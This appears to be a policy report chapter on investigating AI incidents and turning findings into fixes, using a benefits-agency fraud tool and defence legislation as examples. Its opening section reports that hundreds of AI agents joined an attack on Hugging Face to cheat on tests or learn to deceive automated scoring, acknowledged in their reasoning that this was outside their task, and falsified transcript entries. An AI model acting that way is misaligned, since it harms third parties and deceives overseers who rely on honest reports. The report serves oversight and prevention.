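OpenAI and a group of outside researchers published separate reports on 26 August. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the researchers' was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The researchers came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

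Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed and begun to look for ways to cheat. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task.

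The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could deceive it. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that were looking for the scoring method.

The outsiders had good access by the standards of AI companies, but not as much as METR itself had recommended in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what METR thought investigators would need:

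| Access that METR recommended | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | One of the two, but not the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of agents' activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Ability to search training data for similar behaviour | How the behaviour arose in training was out of scope |

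OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts. It twice invited the investigators back, for six days in all, and gave them a much larger set of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues substantially revised their report each time, so the original inquiry would have produced a noticeably poorer account.

Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments, and the investigators could not rule out subtler changes they had missed. There was also far too much material to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They made errors that took the investigators some time to catch, and tended to accept the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reviewing. An agency investigating a large failure will face the same choice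 between reading too little and trusting an AI summary. It should at least use a model that played no part in the incident, and have people check a random sample of the results.

OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It defined the period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the earlier messages in training and the later break-in to its own systems. The agreed questions excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators state that the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also disclose that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and editing. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right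 of entry wouldn't have had to weigh that concern.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief, concludes that the voluntary inquiries produced concrete lessons but were too limited in scope to answer some important questions. The exclusions indicate several: no outsider established whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's repairs will work. OpenAI calls the event an outlier that required a rare combination of conditions. The Decoder reports that by May METR had documented 44 incidents at several companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Most may have been far less serious, but the number is a reason for someone other than OpenAI to check whether the event was an outlier.

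GovAI notes that California officials considered the breach below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI recommends requiring one for sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses, and specifying which data developers must preserve. It also recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever runs it, which would have let Hugging Face learn who had attacked it several days sooner.

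An agency that buys AI from a vendor, like an outside researcher, may see only the records that the vendor chooses to share. The agency can use its contract to secure the right to see the relevant logs, interview the vendor's staff and test the version that failed. It should also reserve the right to choose the investigator and publish the findings.

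## How findings change systems and practice

The investigation at the benefits agency found three causes of the wrongful stop. The tool treated a second address as a sign of fraud, the screen gave no reasons for the score, and the caseworker had four minutes per file. The agency had removed the address rule by the time the investigators finished on 20 May, but the screen still gives no reasons and caseworkers still have four minutes per file.

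### From a finding to a closed case

A recommendation to "strengthen oversight of the tool" is too vague for anyone to carry out or check. The agency needs a specific change, an owner with the authority and budget to make it, a deadline, and a test that could fail:

| Cause | Change | Owner | Deadline | Test before closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool treats a second address as suspicious | Remove the rule | Head of the fraud programme | Done 11 May | Rerun the 60 wrongly stopped files on this version and every later one |
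| Screen gives no reasons | Show the date of the address and any tenancy letter beside the score | Head of software | 31 July | Caseworkers miss fewer wrong flags in a trial |
| Four minutes per file | Allow twelve minutes | Director of operations | 30 September | Logs show that caseworkers get the time and miss fewer wrong flags |

An owner may have good reasons to refuse a change, such as its cost. The owner should give those reasons in writing, and a named senior official should accept the remaining risk.

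After the change, the agency should test for new problems as well as the old one. Removing the address rule might stop the tool from catching people who use a false second address to claim twice, so the retest should include some of their files. A fix can also contribute to the next accident, as the standby order for Patriot launchers did in 2003.

The agency should record both the date it made a change and the date it confirmed that the change worked. It should close the case only after that confirmation, and reopen it if the fault returns. In the phases Abraham and colleagues describe, a type of incident can go from "mitigated" back to "unmitigated" if a control stops working. A single software update can cause a control to stop working.

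Other agencies using the same tool need a warning long before the case is closed. The first notice can be just an instruction to check flags on people who have moved, and a later one can describe the tested fix. GovAI recommends similar duties for AI developers, including follow-up to make sure they carry out their planned repairs.

### The House bill's rule on continued use

The House Armed Services Committee's May draft of the defence bill would require the department to validate that the mitigation measures in a department-wide corrective action plan are in place "before continued operational use" of a system.

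Suppose several commands use a targeting tool that presents old map records as current. The plan might require the tool to show each record's date and to block recommendations that rely on records more than a year old. The commands would have to stop using the tool until both changes were made.

The rule requires proof that the department has made a change, but not that the change works. It covers mitigation measures "if any", so a plan with no measures would leave nothing to validate. It also applies only to department-wide cases. Because the draft doesn't define that category, an official who wanted to keep a system running could class the incident as programme-level, where restrictions are optional.

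An urgent mission would give officials a strong reason to use these weak points, because the section has no waiver. If the faulty system is protecting a base from missiles, switching it off could kill more people than the fault would. A commander would probably keep it on, and officials might then downgrade the incident or write a plan that consists of a warning memo. An explicit waiver would at least put the decision on record.

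The same draft has a model for such a waiver in its proposed ban on the department buying quantum computers it has not validated. The Secretary could waive the ban case by case and would have 15 days to send Congress a notice and justification. Notice to Congress is not enough for AI in combat, since a faulty tool could contribute to many strikes in 15 days. A waiver should also expire within days unless the Secretary renews it, require a warning to every unit that uses the system, and impose temporary limits, such as keeping an air defence system in semi-automatic mode. These terms would fit in another section of the draft, which calls for safeguards and notifications when a system gets "conditional or temporary operational use".

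Congress is willing to set such conditions for aircraft. The negotiated text from the U.S. House of Representatives would bar trainee pilots from operating the T-7, a new training jet, pending tests and corrective actions. This is an easier case because training flights can usually be postponed.

The department would also need people to check the fixes. Its office for responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). That month the department counted 378 AI uses (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), or 126 for each person in the office. The bill, still a proposal, does not assign the checking to that office, but whichever official did it would face the same number of systems.

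### Where a finding should go

An agency that repairs a faulty tool should also correct the assumptions that let the fault through. If its risk assessment assumed that caseworkers would catch 95% of wrong flags and they catch 90%, they miss twice as many as assumed, and the harm is twice what the agency expected. The agency should replace the assumed figure with the measured one and check what else relied on the old figure.

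The 60 files belong in the set of cases that every new version must pass. The agency should add some real frauds that involve a second address, or the vendor could pass by never flagging anyone who has moved. It should also keep some files secret, because a vendor that has seen all of them can adjust the tool to those files without fixing the general problem.

Contracts come up for renewal only every few years, so the agency should keep a list of clauses it wants to add. After this incident, the list might include longer log retention, notice of faults that other customers find, and a right to go back to the previous version. Caseworkers should train on the actual mistakes and see the outcome only after they have decided. The staffing budget has to include the extra 667 hours a year that twelve-minute reviews require, or staff will not be able to follow the new time limit.

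Some findings should lead the agency to suspend or retire the tool. Setting the limit for such action is easier before launch, when nobody has a failing project to defend. Checks at the benefits agency usually find about eight wrongful stops a month. The agency might decide that if they find more than 20, the tool may still flag claims, but no payment stops until a second person has read the whole file. That protects claimants without giving up on finding fraud. Retiring the tool makes sense if repeated repairs don't work or if it adds little even when it works, as Amsterdam concluded about Smart Check.

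### Strong and weak fixes

Safety specialists rank fixes by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. Many hospitals use a ranking from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Applied to the benefits agency, it looks roughly like this:

| Strength | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Removes the hazard or makes the error very hard to commit | Delete the address rule; block a stop until the claimant has had a chance to reply |
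| Medium | Makes the error less likely, but people must still notice it | Show the tenancy letter beside the score; allow more time per file |
| Weak | Relies on people to be more careful | Retraining, a reminder, a new policy, a second signature |

The second signature counts as weak because the supervisor's check is rarely independent of the caseworker's.

*Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (2025) gives a hospital example of a strong fix. Staff had been able to alter the criteria that trigger an emergency call for a patient. The recommendation was to change the electronic record so that only a doctor of a certain seniority could authorise this. A reminder to consult a senior doctor would have had the same aim, but a busy nurse could forget it.

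Hospital investigators rarely recommend strong fixes. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, a review of research on local investigations, found that less than 7% of recommendations could count as strong or focused on the system. *Our first review* covered two years of root cause analyses from Hong Kong's public hospitals and rated about 5% of the recommendations strong and 71% weak. In an Australian study of 227 analyses, Peter Hibbert and colleagues rated 8% strong, 44% medium and 48% weak. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* cites American research in which training and policy reinforcement were the most common results.

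Weak fixes are common partly because investigators often lack training, and some methods steer them towards what individuals did. Such fixes are also cheap and quick, and a hospital can make them itself, whereas a supplier may take two years to redesign a record system. Weak fixes can be sensible as a stopgap. An agency that discovers the address fault should tell caseworkers the same day and remove the rule when the vendor is ready.

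*Grading recommendations for enhanced patient safety in sentinel event analysis* reports that the frequency of events causing death or serious harm has stayed essentially the same in recent years. It cites a survey of Dutch hospital executives, most of whom said that such events recurred and thought that weak recommendations might be partly to blame.

This evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that stronger fixes would have prevented the repeats. The executives gave an opinion, and the number of recorded events could stay steady even as safety improves if hospitals now recognise more of them. The grades are predictions about what will work, not measurements. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* notes that researchers have not rigorously studied whether root cause analysis works. An agency should therefore use the ranking to choose what to try first, and measure the result.

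### Retraining, a new display or a higher threshold

Suppose the benefits agency had compared several repairs before it removed the address rule. At that point the tool produced 1,000 wrong flags a year, 300 of them from the address rule. Caseworkers missed 60 of those 300 and 40 of the other 700. The agency makes these guesses:

- Retraining raises the share of wrong flags that caseworkers catch from 90% to 92%, but the effect wears off after six months.
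- A display with the address date and the tenancy letter cuts the share of address errors that caseworkers miss from 20% to 8%.
- A higher threshold for suspicion reduces the flags from 5,000 to 4,000 and the wrong ones from 1,000 to 600.

| Repair | Wrong flags | Share missed | Wrongful stops a year | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | |
| Retraining | 1,000 | 9% | 90 | The agency must repeat it |
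| New display | 1,000 | 6.4% | 64 | Does little for other errors |
| Higher threshold | 600 | 10% | 60 | The tool makes 600 fewer correct flags |
| Removing the address rule | 700 | 5.7% | 40 | The tool may miss some frauds |

The threshold result is the least certain. The wrong flags that remain all have high scores, so caseworkers may find them more convincing. If caseworkers caught only 80% of these flags, 120 people would wrongly lose payment, more than before the change.

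To judge whether the changes worked, the agency can recheck a random sample of upheld flags and estimate the number of wrongful stops per 1,000 claims screened. Training certificates are not enough, because they show only that caseworkers attended. For the threshold and the address rule, the agency should also check a sample of claims that the tool did not flag, to estimate how many frauds it now misses.

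Comparing the months before and after a change can mislead. Agencies tend to act after an unusually bad month, and the next month is usually better even if they do nothing. If the change is a new display for caseworkers, for example, it is safer to give it to a randomly chosen group while the others keep the old one.

The agency can work out how many wrong flags each group must review. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number is roughly:

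*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of wrong flags that caseworkers miss with the old and new displays. Detecting a drop from 10% to 6.4% across all wrong flags requires about 900 wrong flags in each group, which would take almost two years to accumulate. Detecting a drop from 20% to 8% for address errors alone requires only about 130 in each group.

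The agency could get that many within weeks. It already has last year's 300 wrong address flags and knows the right answers, so it could mix them with ordinary files and give caseworkers 150 with each display. The formula treats every review as independent, so the agency should spread the files among many caseworkers. People are also more careful in a trial than in everyday work, so the agency should confirm the result by rechecking live cases.

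### How often recommendations lead to action

An outside body that cannot order changes can still publicly track responses to its advice. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) publishes each recommendation with the recipient's replies, and marks the replies acceptable or unacceptable. The US transport department has 90 days to answer recommendations addressed to it. Recipients have acted acceptably on a little over 80% of the recommendations the NTSB has made since 1967.

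GAO measures the share of its recommendations that agencies implement within four years. That share was 70% in fiscal year 2024, down from 75% a year earlier. The two bodies' rates are not directly comparable because only GAO's has a four-year limit.

Neither rate measures how much harm the advice prevented. A body could raise its rate by recommending more reminders and training, which recipients readily accept. The refused or delayed recommendations can be the most valuable. The NTSB first called for automatic train control after a collision in 1969. Congress required it in 2008, after a crash that killed 25 people, and railways finished installing it in 2020. By the NTSB's count, automatic train control could have prevented more than 150 accidents that killed more than 300 people.

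Public pressure can also work quickly. In March 2025, about six weeks after the collision near Reagan National Airport, the NTSB urged the FAA to close part of a helicopter route when aircraft were using certain runways. The FAA restricted the route within days, ten months before the final report. The restriction was a strong fix because it removed the hazard instead of relying on pilots to be more vigilant.

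When an agency doesn't act on an auditor's recommendations, the auditor's next step is to ask the legislature to intervene. In October, GAO recommended that Congress consider directing the Pentagon to implement GAO's earlier recommendations on AI. The negotiated defence bill has a section directing the Pentagon to implement GAO's recommendations on the F-35 fighter. An agency's own list of fixes doesn't have this legislative backing, so the agency's overseer should automatically receive a list of those that are overdue.

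### Whether reporting reduces harm

Critics object that reporting systems collect many reports but change little. Carl Macrae argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health care had copied aviation's practice of collecting reports but not enough of the investigation and follow-up that made the reports useful.

American hospital data lend some support to this. Hospitals' reporting systems captured a much larger share of harm events in the federal inspector general's second study than in the first. But the same office found that the share of hospitalised Medicare patients who suffered harm fell only from 27% in October 2008 to 25% in October 2018. The patients and review methods were not identical, so the true change could be larger or smaller, but a very large benefit from reporting should have been visible.

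People often cite aviation as evidence that incident reporting improves safety. A joint government and industry safety team, which used accident and incident data to choose improvements, estimated that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. But airlines also had newer aircraft, better simulators and improved warning systems in those years, and nobody can say how much of the gain came from reports.

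The crash of TWA Flight 514 led to NASA's reporting system, but it also prompted the FAA to require airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. This makes it hard to separate the effects of the two changes. If fewer aircraft flew into mountains afterwards, the warning device probably contributed more than the reporting system did.

Comparisons between organisations have problems too. Accidents fell faster at the US railways that joined the confidential reporting system, but those railways had volunteered, so they may have differed from the others in other ways. The drop in data-breach complaints that Wei and Heim cite is somewhat better evidence. It occurred in states that closed a gap in their reporting laws, but it may have happened because companies wanted to avoid a public report, not because they learned anything.

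A government that wants better evidence could introduce reporting at randomly chosen offices first and at the others a year later. It would have to measure harm by rechecking decisions, because the number of reports could rise even as an office became safer.

The argument for reporting rests more on individual cases than on overall statistics. In 1998 the main US hospital accreditor reviewed reports of 10 deaths from potassium chloride, most of them after staff had injected the concentrated drug by mistake. It advised hospitals to remove the concentrate from the wards. Removing it prevents staff there from picking it up by mistake, so it is reasonable to expect that this saved lives. But the reports helped only because the accreditor read them together and chose a strong fix.

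### Sharing lessons that contain secrets

Michigan stopped MiDAS's automated fraud findings in August 2015, the same year Australia started Robodebt with much the same averaging error. A shared warning might have helped, although Australian officials already had legal advice that should have stopped them.

Agencies in the same country often fail to share such lessons too. Wei and Heim note that information flows matter more when there are several reporting systems, and they suggest a common standard as one solution. They cite a US directory of dam incidents that combines material from federal programmes, engineers, professional bodies and private collections. According to GAO, the Pentagon's AI office plans to gather and share lessons across the department, but these are lessons from responsible-AI tools and best practices, so lessons from failures would need a separate effort.

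Secrecy makes findings harder to share, but other users rarely need the secret details. Intelligence agencies already write some reports with a "tear line" and put a version for readers with a lower clearance below it. An agency reporting a mistaken strike could keep the location, sensors and unit above the line. Below it, the agency could explain that the tool showed a location record without its date, that the reviewer had no recent image, and that other units should check for both.

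Companies' trade secrets need a different arrangement. US officials can face prosecution for disclosing them without authorisation, so a cautious lawyer may block a useful warning. A contract can prevent this by letting the agency tell other government users about any fault, what triggers it and how to work around it, without letting the agency share the vendor's code. Airlines solved a similar problem by giving their flight data to MITRE, a nonprofit, which analyses it for the FAA and the industry without revealing one airline's records to another. This works for common events, but if only two agencies use a tool, each can tell which of them had the failure.

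Removing details can also leave a notice so vague that staff cannot act on it, such as "An AI tool produced inaccurate results; staff should take care." A useful notice identifies the product and version, the condition that triggers the fault, what the reviewer could not see, and a check that takes an hour. For example, a notice might read, "Version 4.2 may wrongly flag people who have moved. Pull 50 upheld flags with a second address and look for a tenancy letter."

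The office that sends the notice also needs to know whether anyone acted on it. The NRC's information notices ask nuclear plants to consider a problem but require no reply, while its bulletins require a written answer. When a fault is stopping people's payments, a central AI office should require each agency to reply with how many cases it checked and how many had the fault.
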